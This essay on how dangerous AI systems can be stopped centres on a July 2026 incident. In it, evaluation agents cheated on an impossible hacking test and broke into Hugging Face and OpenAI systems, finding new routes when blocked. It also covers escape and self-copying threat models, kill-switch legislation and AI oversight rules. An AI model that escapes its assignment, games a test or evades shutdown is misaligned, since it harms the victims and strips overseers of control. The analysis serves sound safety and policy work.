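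Investigators also needed AI to analyse so many records, which created two further problems. First, the leading commercial models that Hugging Face tried refused to analyse its logs because the material looked like an attack. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours work that would normally take days. It advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. Second, METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, and that model had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out.

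Deactivating a dangerous model also makes it harder to study. OpenAI encrypted and deactivated the main model after the attack, so METR could read what its agents had done but could not run new experiments to see when it would do the same again. A secure facility where outside investigators could run a dangerous model for a limited time would mostly solve this problem, but it would be one more place where somebody could steal the weights.

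### When copies multiply

None of the accounts of the Hugging Face attack describes a model copying its own weights. If a system did start copying itself, responders would have to remove copies faster than it made new ones. Suppose the number of copies doubles every day and responders then remove a share r of them. After one day, N copies become 2(1 − r)N, so the number falls only if responders remove more than half of the copies each day. The table starts with 1,000 copies.

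| Share removed each day | Copies after 10 days | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | about 6,200 | about 237,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 60% | about 107 | about 1 |
| 80% | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

Even if a team removes 40% of all copies every day, the number of copies keeps growing. Delay also makes the system harder to stop. If responders need a week to identify it, as they did in July, the 1,000 copies become 128,000. Removing 60% a day, responders would then need about 22 days just to get back to 1,000.

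Slowing the copying can help more than removing copies faster. If the population grows by a factor of g each day, responders have to remove more than 1 − 1/g of it daily to shrink it. That share is 50% if the copies double each day, but about 9% if they increase by only 10%. At the slower rate, a team that could remove only 40% a day would reduce 1,000 copies to about 16 in ten days. Cloud companies can slow the growth by checking who rents their machines, limiting how quickly new customers can expand, and sharing the names of suspicious accounts with each other.

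Real growth would not follow the formula for long. A very large model needs expensive chips, and it would soon run out of machines it could rent or break into. But responders would first find the copies that are easiest to find, so a team that removes 60% on the first day may remove only 20% on the tenth. A single overlooked copy would also be enough to restart the growth, since ten doublings would turn it into 1,024. The formula also counts only running copies, not those stored on disconnected drives.

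Somebody could also deliberately build an agent with no off switch. The builder might give it money and accounts with several cloud companies, tell it to rent a new machine whenever it loses one, and then delete their own access to it. Courts could order the builder to stop the agent, but the builder would be unable to. Responders would have to get all of its banks and cloud companies to cut off its money and machines at about the same time, because the agent could use any account they missed to open others.

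### Circuit breakers and escalation

How drastic a response should be depends partly on whether the system is working against the responders. According to Gruetzemacher, an automatic circuit breaker is usually enough when the loss of control is accidental. An adversarial system adapts to whatever responders do, so Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of stronger measures, with somebody deliberately authorising each one.

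His two categories differ in how politically difficult they are to adopt. Operators can install circuit breakers now, much as nuclear plants have automatic shutdown systems, because nobody has to decide in advance that a particular AI system is an enemy. The stronger measures require the kind of authority that governments reserve for national emergencies.

The July attack doesn't fit neatly into either category, and Gruetzemacher accepts that some cases overlap. The agents were trying to pass a test and had no evident goal of escaping human control, but when OpenAI closed one route, they found another. An automatic cut-off would have given responders more time without solving the problem. Responders should probably classify a system by how it reacts to their measures, since they can observe that within hours, while its goals may stay in dispute for months.

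Gruetzemacher bases the stronger measures on what an escaped system needs to survive. He lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity, and thinks a system would need all five to operate worldwide, though fewer might be enough in one region. For today's systems, data centres and networks matter most. A system that depends on human technicians for repairs would gradually lose its hardware if people refused to maintain it, and it could not rely on robot factories that have not yet been built.

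Some safeguards have to be built long before an emergency. Gruetzemacher cites research at RAND on security designs that rest on physical and mathematical limits, which even a superintelligent system could not overcome. For example, robots could require a cryptographic authorisation held by people, and power stations could have a manual shutdown that no network can reach. Such designs would push an escaped system towards methods with a high risk of discovery, such as persuading an employee to help it.

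He also wants societies to stockpile food, medicines and spare electrical equipment so that an emergency shutdown does less harm. Leaders who know that hospitals can run for a week without the internet are more likely to order a shutdown while it can still work. Gruetzemacher hopes that preparation might also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. This is more speculative because it assumes that the system would weigh its chances before acting. The agents in July may not have done so, since they attacked OpenAI's own systems in ways that its security tools could detect.

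### Three last resorts

If a system has spread across the world and ordinary removal is failing, the remaining options are much more destructive. Gruetzemacher mentions a 2025 analysis by Michael Vermeer of RAND that considered three: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools used against the rogue system.

A nuclear explosion far above the atmosphere sends out a pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a huge area. In 1962 an American test called Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres up, put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. The pulse reaches only places with a direct line of sight to the explosion. An explosion 400 kilometres up reaches a circle with a radius of about 2,200 kilometres, or 3% of the Earth's surface. Covering the whole planet would take at least 34 such explosions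 even if the circles did not overlap, and the pulse is much weaker in some parts of each circle than in others.

Several states have the missiles and warheads to attempt this, but it might well fail. Shielded or underground equipment could survive, as could unplugged drives. The damage to everyone else would be enormous, since hospitals, water pumps and food distribution need electricity, and large transformers take months or years to replace. Other nuclear powers would see the launches and might take them for an attack. In the terms used earlier for evaluation results, F would be close to the harm of the catastrophe, while a few surviving copies of the system could reduce M to almost nothing.

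Shutting down the internet would be less violent and partly reversible, but there is no central switch. Tens of thousands of separately managed networks exchange traffic by agreement, and their operators or governments would have to act together. One government can shut down the internet within its borders, as Egypt's did in 2011 when it cut off most of the country for about five days by giving orders to a few providers. A worldwide shutdown would need the same decision in nearly every country, including some whose governments might suspect a trick or think the danger was for others to deal with.

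Shutting down the internet would slow the growth of copies, but it would not delete any, and they could continue to run on the machines they already occupied. If copies can't spread at all, then g is 1, and any rate of removal will eventually work. But responders also use the internet to find copies and to talk to each other, so they would first need separate radio or satellite links. Card payments, hospital records and the delivery of food and fuel would fail in many places within days. A short shutdown of a few regions or cloud companies seems much more practical, if the system hasn't already spread beyond them.

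The third option is to release AI programs that search for the rogue system's copies and delete them, or occupy the computing power the system needs. This would do the least damage if it worked, and governments could prepare it in secret. Somebody did something similar in 2003 by releasing a worm called Welchia, which removed another worm, Blaster, from infected computers and tried to install the patch against it. But Welchia produced so much traffic that it clogged networks itself.

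An AI program able to break into millions of machines would be more dangerous than Welchia if it misjudged its target or if somebody took control of it. It would also have to match the system it was targeting, which is hardest in the cases where a government would be desperate enough to use it. The program could be much safer if it only searched for copies and reported them to the machines' owners, who would then remove them. This is slower, and by the earlier calculation it would work only if the owners removed copies faster than new ones were made.

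RAND's exercise gives little reason for confidence in any late response. Many participants thought existing capabilities would not be enough to respond to the attack in the scenario. They said an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was responsible, because it had already spread so far. They prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

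### Practising a stop

AI companies could run stop drills to find problems that their written plans don't show, much as fire drills reveal locked exits. A useful drill would begin late on a Saturday, with a harmless agent behaving like an intruder to trigger a realistic alert. The organisers would measure how long it takes for someone to order a stop, and how long until the last copy has stopped. They should hide one copy in a project that few people remember, because OpenAI overlooked one like that until 29 July.

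The drill should continue into recovery. Responders could restore the service while the organisers check whether an old password still works or a forgotten script restarts the agent. The drill should also test what happens when the person on call doesn't answer. OpenAI is working on a system that will end an evaluation automatically if staff don't respond to an alert in time. The system would have to withstand tampering, and the company would have to accept that it will sometimes end a valuable run unnecessarily.

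Drills are most useful where people depend on an AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how institutions could gradually lose control by delegating more and more decisions. A hospital that can no longer schedule operations without its AI system can't turn the system off without disrupting care. Turning it off for an hour every month would test whether staff can still do the scheduling themselves, and would keep them in practice.

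### A failed test or a warning shot

Sceptics regard the incidents of 2026 as failures of testing, and several details of the July attack support this view. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that its public products use, and METR thinks the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, which gave the agents a strong incentive to cheat. The confirmed loss included five collections of solutions to hacking tests, and Hugging Face found no changes to the models and data that its users rely on. OpenAI was able to stop the runs when it finally decided to. All this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people had not lost control of AI.

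Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is much more pessimistic. Writing for herself on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she calls the attack "a major warning shot" and fears it might be the last. According to noze's second article, she also wrote that the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and some of her readers disagreed.

Her estimate is hard to assess, because the remaining steps may be much more difficult than the ones the agents completed. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence. The attack is good evidence that agents can cooperate on a large scale to break into a company, and that some will do so unasked. But it doesn't show that they could have survived a determined attempt to stop them, because OpenAI kept control of the weights and the power supply throughout.

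But the test was not contained, because its agents spent days inside another company's systems. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. METR examined 533 agents because they were already active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack anyway. Better-designed tests would remove much of the temptation, but customers will also give agents impossible tasks by mistake. The delays in the response also had little to do with testing. On-call staff let the run continue, and two companies each held half of the evidence. The same mistakes could have happened with a more dangerous system.

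More evidence about other incidents would help settle the disagreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, including escapes from test environments and fabricated results. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. METR's own inquiry into the July attack covered events only up to 13 July, and the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July has had no independent investigation.

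## Who may order a stop, and whether an AI system may carry it out

Who may lawfully stop an AI system depends largely on who owns the computers it runs on, so the answer can differ between copies of the same agent. In July 2026, OpenAI needed nobody's permission to stop its agents because the models ran on its own hardware, while Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems.

### One agent in three places

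Suppose a Californian company sells an AI agent that manages computer networks, and the agent starts breaking into hospital computer systems unprompted. It runs on the company's servers and on machines the company rents from a cloud provider. It has also broken into forty private computers in American homes and small offices and installed a compressed copy of its model on each. The copies work independently, so stopping the agent on the company's servers, for example, would not stop it on the rented machines or the private computers.

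| | Company's servers | Rented cloud machines | Forty private computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | May stop and delete the agent | May stop and delete the agent | May not enter without the owner's consent |
| Cloud provider | No power | May suspend the account under its terms | No power |
| Regulator | No general power in the US | No general power in the US | Nobody yet |
| Court | May order the developer to stop | May order the developer or the provider to stop | May authorise police to remove the agent |
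| Hospital under attack | May sue | May complain to the provider or sue | May block their traffic but not enter them |

The company can turn off its own servers immediately. If it refuses, a hospital or a state attorney general can ask a court for an injunction, and in an emergency a judge can hear only one side and issue a temporary one within days. ITWeb reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models and thinks developers can be held legally accountable if they fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models. A subpoena only obtains information, so he would still need a court order to stop an agent.

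The cloud provider can probably act fastest if the company hesitates. Standard cloud contracts let a provider suspend an account that threatens other people's security, and the provider doesn't have to establish why the agent is attacking. But it may not know which of the company's machines run the agent, and suspending all of them would also cut off customers who depend on the company's other services. The contract doesn't require a suspension, so a provider that wants to keep a large customer may wait for a court order.

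Each owner of a private computer may delete the agent or let somebody else do it. The company could publish a removal tool and ask the owners to run it. Even if thirty-five owners run it, the other five copies can keep attacking and spreading.

### Removing the agent under a warrant

American police can ask a judge for permission to remove malicious code from computers whose owners don't respond. They have done this with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled remotely. In 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the government replace the servers controlling the Coreflood botnet and send infected computers a command to stop running the malicious code. In 2021 the FBI deleted hackers' back doors from hundreds of email servers but left the owners to fix the flaws that had let the hackers in. In an operation that ended in January 2025, the FBI removed a spying program called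 PlugX from about 4,200 computers by sending the program's own self-delete command. It had first tested that the command affected nothing else on the computers.

Since 2016, Rule 41 of the federal rules of criminal procedure has allowed one judge to authorise remote access to hijacked computers across the country, provided they are in at least five of the 94 federal districts. One warrant could therefore cover all forty computers if they were in eleven districts, but the police would normally need three warrants if they were in only three. The police must also make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but may do so afterwards.

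An AI agent would be harder to remove than PlugX. The FBI could test its removal command because every copy of PlugX responded in the same way, whereas an agent might rename its files, rewrite its tools or not respond to the command. A method that works on one computer might fail on another or damage it. The judge would then have to approve a purpose and a set of limits instead of one tested command.

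The five-district rule may also leave a legal gap. It applies to investigations of computer crime, and the relevant offences require somebody to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If the agent spread without anyone wanting it to, there may be no such person. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that concepts such as intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI systems. Prosecutors could reply that they are investigating whether someone at the company was responsible, and a judge might well accept that argument in an emergency. It would be safer for Congress to allow such warrants even where nobody has committed a crime.

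### Why victims may not strike back

A hospital may disconnect its own machines, block traffic from the forty computers and give its records to the FBI. But it may not log in to a dentist's computer that is attacking the hospital and delete the agent there. The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. It exempts lawful police and intelligence work but not victims. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no exemption for victims either.

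The ban also covers the company that developed the agent. If the company had built in a command that makes every copy erase itself, sending that command to a stranger's computer without the owner's consent or a court order could still be a crime. Paying customers might consent in advance by accepting a licence, but the forty owners never accepted one.

In 2017 and 2019, members of Congress proposed letting victims take limited action on an attacker's computer after notifying the FBI. Neither bill passed. Supporters reasonably complained that the police are too few and too slow to help most victims. But the computer that seems to be attacking often belongs to another victim. If the hospital identified each computer correctly 95% of the time and acted against forty, it would hit two wrong ones on average, and one of them might belong to a clinic. Several victims striking back at once could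 also destroy evidence investigators need. A judge on call at all hours, with specialists ready to carry out the warrant, would address much of the complaint about speed without letting victims judge their own cases.

### What regulators can order now

The European Union has the clearest power to take a model off the market. *Article 93* of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Before asking, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it can make any promises the developer offers there legally binding.

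This power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum fine would exceed €9 billion. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Christoph's main doubt is about staff, since the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small and few independent experts are qualified to evaluate them.

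In the example, the Commission could stop the company from offering its model in Europe. This would not delete any of the forty copies, because a recall works only if the developer can get the product back. The Commission's power probably wouldn't cover a model that the company uses only internally, since that model isn't on the market.

The United States has no equivalent law, but a government order led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to leading AI models. The government let a few vetted users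 back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic did not challenge the order in court.

The order's legal basis is uncertain. Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), thinks the government probably relied on a power to tell a single company, without prior consultation, that it needs an export licence. Sending model weights abroad fits the usual meaning of an export. Answering a foreigner's question from a server in America fits much less well. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order stretched export law to cover the use of a model.

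Even if interpreted generously, export law would be a poor way to deal with the agent in the example, because it concerns who may receive a technology. The hospitals need somebody to stop a program that is already running, and the agent could continue its attacks from California even if the company cut off every foreign user.

Powers over communications networks are broader, but governments designed them for different emergencies. Section 706 of the US Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Congress wrote it long before the internet, and lawyers disagree about how much it covers. In Britain, a minister can require a network provider to suspend its service to protect public safety or national security. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can issue emergency directives, but only to civilian federal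 agencies. Each of these powers would either fail to stop forty computers or do far too much damage in the process.

### Proposed duties to keep an off switch

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some AI developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control. It would have applied to models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers. The developer would have held the switch and the state would have had to go to court, so TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* goes a little too far when it calls the bill the most direct attempt to legislate a kill switch that governments could use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it covered models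 by their size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings.

The proposals of 2026 differ mainly in who decides on a stop and when.

| Proposal | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | When it judges a stop necessary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security | After a specified kind of incident |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | On an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
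| California's proposal | State authorities | When the danger is grave and the company can't or won't act |

The most detailed proposal is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. It would cover systems developed with over $100 million of computing power, if the operator offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The operator would have to be able to cut off users, stop the model from producing outputs and shut it down. After an incident, the secretary could order measures proportionate to the danger. The operator would have to preserve the weights, notify users where feasible and confirm that it had obeyed. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that officials would get no direct access to the operator's servers.

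The agent in the example would trigger this power because it is pursuing a goal that its developer never intended. The secretary could have it stopped on the company's servers and in the cloud, but would gain no authority over the forty private computers. The secretary also could not act on an alarming evaluation alone, since an incident must already have occurred. The FRONTIER Act would allow earlier action. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an imminent catastrophic risk.

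Lieu's bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began in such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. A simple amendment would limit the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test.

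The penalty may also be too low. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. If the model made $30 million a day in profit, the company would lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The attorney general could still ask a court to enforce the order, but that takes time.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let companies decide whether to stop their own systems. He tried to rush it through the Senate on 16 September, but Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Thresholds for size and revenue, like those in Lieu's bill, mostly answer this objection. But leaving the decision to companies would achieve little when a company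 refuses to believe its system is dangerous.

California's proposal, which Newsom unveiled in November, gives the company the first chance to act. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a state shutdown order would stay in force while the company appealed. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The state's report acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are hard to disable.

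An off switch can be dangerous, as the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues. If hospitals across a country relied on one model, a hostile state that stole the switch could disrupt them all at once. The hospitals could reduce this danger by keeping an older model or a manual procedure ready. Lieu's bill would have officials consider whether to require that companies be able to move customers to a backup.

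None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), expects them to have difficulty passing AI legislation because President Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees interest in both parties but can't predict what will pass.

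### When a stop is justified

The June order shows what can go wrong when officials have a powerful tool but no rules for using it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has neither a standard process for evaluating the security risks of leading models nor proportionate remedies for the risks it finds.

The two sides disagreed about basic facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other companies' public models could also find. An independent laboratory could have repeated the test on Fable and its competitors, probably within days. Lieu's bill wouldn't require such a test. The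 secretary would only have to determine that an incident had occurred, and the bill states no standard of proof.

The more harm a measure could do, the more evidence it should require, as with acting on an evaluation result. A log that shows the agent attacking a hospital is enough to suspend its cloud account for a few hours. Deleting the only copy of the weights should require confirmation from somebody outside the agency that wants them deleted, because nobody can reverse the deletion and investigators may need the model.

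A stronger measure must also bring enough extra benefit to justify its extra downsides. The invented figures below compare three ways of stopping the agent in the cloud.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agent's machines | $1 million | 80% |
| Suspend all the company's accounts | $20 million | 95% |
| Shut down the whole cloud region | $500 million | 97% |

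If the expected harm is $100 million, suspending the agent's machines prevents $80 million of it. Suspending all the company's accounts would prevent another $15 million but cost another $19 million, so it isn't justified. It would be justified if the expected harm were $1 billion. Shutting down the region prevents only another 2% of the harm, so it is better than suspending the accounts only if the expected harm exceeds $24 billion. Officials should compare each measure with the next mildest one, because an official who compares the region's shutdown with doing nothing will approve it much too easily.

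Officials would normally give notice before taking a measure that harms a business. Under the EU's product rules, a company generally has at least ten working days to respond, but officials can skip this in an emergency. Advance notice is particularly risky with an AI agent, which may read the company's email and copy itself before the order takes effect. It would be better to tell a few named people by telephone and notify everyone else immediately afterwards.

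Review after a stop order has to come quickly to be useful. Under Lieu's bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, with the order still in force. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. But the June order lasted only 18 days, so a court might not have ruled before the order ended. If orders expired after a week unless a judge renewed them, the government would have to justify continuing the stop, and by then it should have better evidence.

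The largest omission is compensation for a mistaken stop. Lieu's bill provides none, and a company might get little from the courts. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court refused to compensate an oil company for facilities in Manila that the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese. Yet Section 706 of the Communications Act provides for compensation when the president uses or controls communications facilities in wartime.

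Officials have too little reason to avoid mistaken stops if the government pays nothing for them, but they may hesitate while hospitals are under attack if they expect blame for every payment. A public fund could compensate people for mistakes made in good faith, with no punishment for the official. It should exclude a company whose negligence caused the alarm, but cover customers who had no part in it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt customers' work overnight.

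### What an AI system may decide by itself

An AI agent can take over a network before officials have worked out whom to call. If the agent in the example takes over another hospital machine every ten minutes, it will have six more after an hour and 144 more after a day. A defending AI system that disconnected the first machine within a minute would prevent nearly all of these takeovers.

Asking a person to approve every action may provide little control. Someone who reviews 200 actions an hour has 18 seconds for each and will soon approve them all. People should decide in advance what the defending system may do, where and for how long, and then review what it did.

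In the example, the company could let a defending AI system immediately pause the agent on the company's servers and cut its network access, while staff would decide whether to delete or restart it. The cloud provider's system could suspend the agent's machines for an hour, after which only a person could extend the suspension. On the private computers, an AI system should only identify and report copies until a judge issues a warrant. The system could then remove the copies within the warrant's limits, with an officer able to stop it.

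The dividing lines are therefore whether people can reverse the action, whose property it affects, and how many others it could harm. These don't always match how drastic a measure looks. Gruetzemacher puts the use of AI against a rogue system in his mildest class, but doing this on somebody else's computer could still be a crime.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also write down how their models should behave when they encounter a dangerous system. In a document it calls a constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, not to help other AI systems behave unsafely, including copies of itself, and to report such behaviour to the people it works for without waiting to be asked. But the constitution's absolute prohibitions restrict Claude's own actions. For example, Claude must never help with a biological weapons attack, but it isn't required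 to prevent every such attack by any means available.

If Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights, Anthropic wants it to stop helping and become passive, without sabotaging anything. If the forty copies in the example followed this instruction, they would stop attacking without being forced to. This is a useful extra safeguard, but a thief could train the behavior away.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells models not to adopt goals of their own, including enforcing the law or morality. Models should stay within the scope their users have agreed to, and a message from another AI system doesn't by itself have the authority of an instruction. Both companies therefore want a model that discovers a dangerous system to tell somebody or decline to take part, rather than act against it on its own initiative.

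The drawback of this restraint is that a model might see an attack coming and be unable to reach anyone in time. But a model that attacks whatever it considers dangerous will sometimes be wrong, and millions of copies could make the same mistake at once. It would also be easy to manipulate with a forged report that a competitor's system had gone rogue. Emergency powers agreed in advance are safer than letting the model judge when to break the rules. These documents describe intentions, however, and AISI's simulations of Astra's supply-chain attacks show that a model doesn't always stay within its assignment.

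### AI systems that obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed a more general rule in *Law-Following AI* (Fordham Law Review, 2025). As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises it, AI agents should refuse to do anything illegal, even when it would serve the person they work for. O'Keefe and his co-authors draw on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. An employee who commits a burglary on a boss's orders is still responsible for it, and so is the boss.

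Suppose a hospital tells its AI system to delete the agent from the forty computers. An obedient system would do it, while a law-following one would refuse and suggest asking the police to get a warrant. This makes the ban on striking back easier to enforce, since the hospital couldn't just find a tool that would break it. The proposal also matters for governments, because an official who wants to disable a critic's computers illegally now needs engineers, who might refuse or tell a journalist. Obedient AI systems would remove that obstacle.

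The rule is harder to apply when the law is unclear. In June, lawyers who specialise in export controls could not be sure whether the government's order was valid, so an AI system could hardly have settled this in seconds. A sensible default would be for the system to take no irreversible action while the authority for it is in doubt. The system would also need a reliable way to check that a warrant is genuine, such as a digital signature from the court.

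Existing laws may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that an action can be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI systems do it at great speed or scale. For example, a person who reports a suspicious account to a cloud provider helps, but an AI system that files a million plausible, mistaken reports could get thousands of innocent accounts suspended without breaking any obvious law.

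### The fear of switching off a rival

Anyone who can stop dangerous AI could also use that power against a competitor or a political opponent. The June order gave people reason to worry about this. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, and did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein adds that the trusted partner who found the weakness was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. R Street, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government can now switch off an American laboratory whenever anyone reports a vulnerability.

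None of this proves that the order was political. Sacks described it as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. But because the order was secret, outsiders can't tell whether it was justified or abusive. CEPA, another think tank, says the order also hurt people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks.

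Days before the order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Published thresholds would provide some of that protection, as would a duty to explain why an order against one model doesn't cover others that do equally badly on the same test. Under these rules, if Anthropic was right about its competitors' models, the government would have had to restrict those as well or leave Fable alone. Whoever raises the alarm should not also test the model or give the order, particularly if they compete with its developer.

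Companies' power to stop AI systems needs similar limits. Some of the largest cloud providers also develop their own models, so they could suspend a smaller rival that depends on their service and use a security risk as the pretext. A regulator could require providers to give written reasons within a day and to restore the service if an independent reviewer rejects those reasons.

Requiring more than one person's consent to a stop makes abuse harder. Suppose each official who could order a stop independently has a 5% chance of agreeing to a wrongful one and a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If one official decides alone, the chance of a wrongful stop is 5% and the chance that nobody can order a needed one is 10%. If any two of three officials must agree, the chance of a wrongful stop falls to 0.7%, and the chance that too few officials are reachable falls to 2.8%. Requiring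 all three would almost eliminate wrongful stops, but at least one official would be unreachable in 27% of emergencies.

Requiring two of three officials to agree is thus better in both respects than relying on one, provided they decide independently. If a president can dismiss all three, they may all give way to the same pressure. At least two should therefore be people the president can't remove, such as judges, so that every stop needs the agreement of at least one of them.

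## Stopping a dangerous AI project in another country

American and Chinese courts cannot order laboratories in each other's countries to stop work. Suppose a government has strong evidence that a rival country will be able to deploy a very powerful AI system within two years, and fears the result. It can accept the deployment, reach an agreement with the rival beforehand, or threaten to harm the rival if it goes ahead.

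Accepting a rival's project carries little risk of war, and governments have sometimes accepted surprisingly large threats. The United States, for example, didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep it from getting the atomic bomb. But acceptance leaves the system's safety and use entirely up to the rival. Coercion doesn't require anyone's consent, but each side may answer the other's threats with bigger ones until they are at war.

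An agreement is the least bad of these options because it avoids both dangers, but it is hard to reach. The two governments would have to agree on the system's uses as well as its safety, because a perfectly aligned system that serves one government may frighten the other as much as a misaligned one. They could probably agree on medical research, but physics would be harder because much of it has military uses. Each government would also need to verify that the other was keeping its promises.

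### Checking that a halt is real

The easiest way to check a promise to halt is through chips, because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list the available methods and grade their technical readiness in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development. Some of their grades, which they call preliminary, are below. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, and "low" means that nobody has a working prototype.

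| Measure | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Track shipments from manufacturers | Establish who received the chips | High |
| Inspect data centres periodically | Check that the chips are still there | High |
| Install limits or off switches at data centres | Restrict or stop the work on site | High |
| Move chips into a few declared data centres | Leave fewer sites to watch | Medium |
| Inspect chip factories | Check how many chips they make, and which kinds | Medium |
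| Build chips that report their own location | Detect smuggling | Low |
| Build chips that enforce limits themselves | Restrict the work without inspectors on site | Low |

Inspectors would start with sales records. If manufacturers have shipped a million advanced chips to a country and inspectors count 950,000 in its data centres, the missing 50,000 would be enough for a large secret project. Satellites can help find them, since a big data centre needs a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. Whistleblowers can help too. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from scientists who defected.

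Inspectors don't have to visit every site. Suppose a country declares 100 data centres and secretly trains a forbidden model in five of them. Inspectors who visit 20 at random have a 68% chance of visiting at least one of the five. If they choose again at random every three months, the chance over a year is 99%.

Recognising forbidden work inside a data centre is harder than counting chips. A data centre that is training a model can look much like one that is answering customers' questions. One solution is to slow the connections between chips. This would hinder training much more than ordinary use, because training a very large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while a small group of chips can answer questions by itself.

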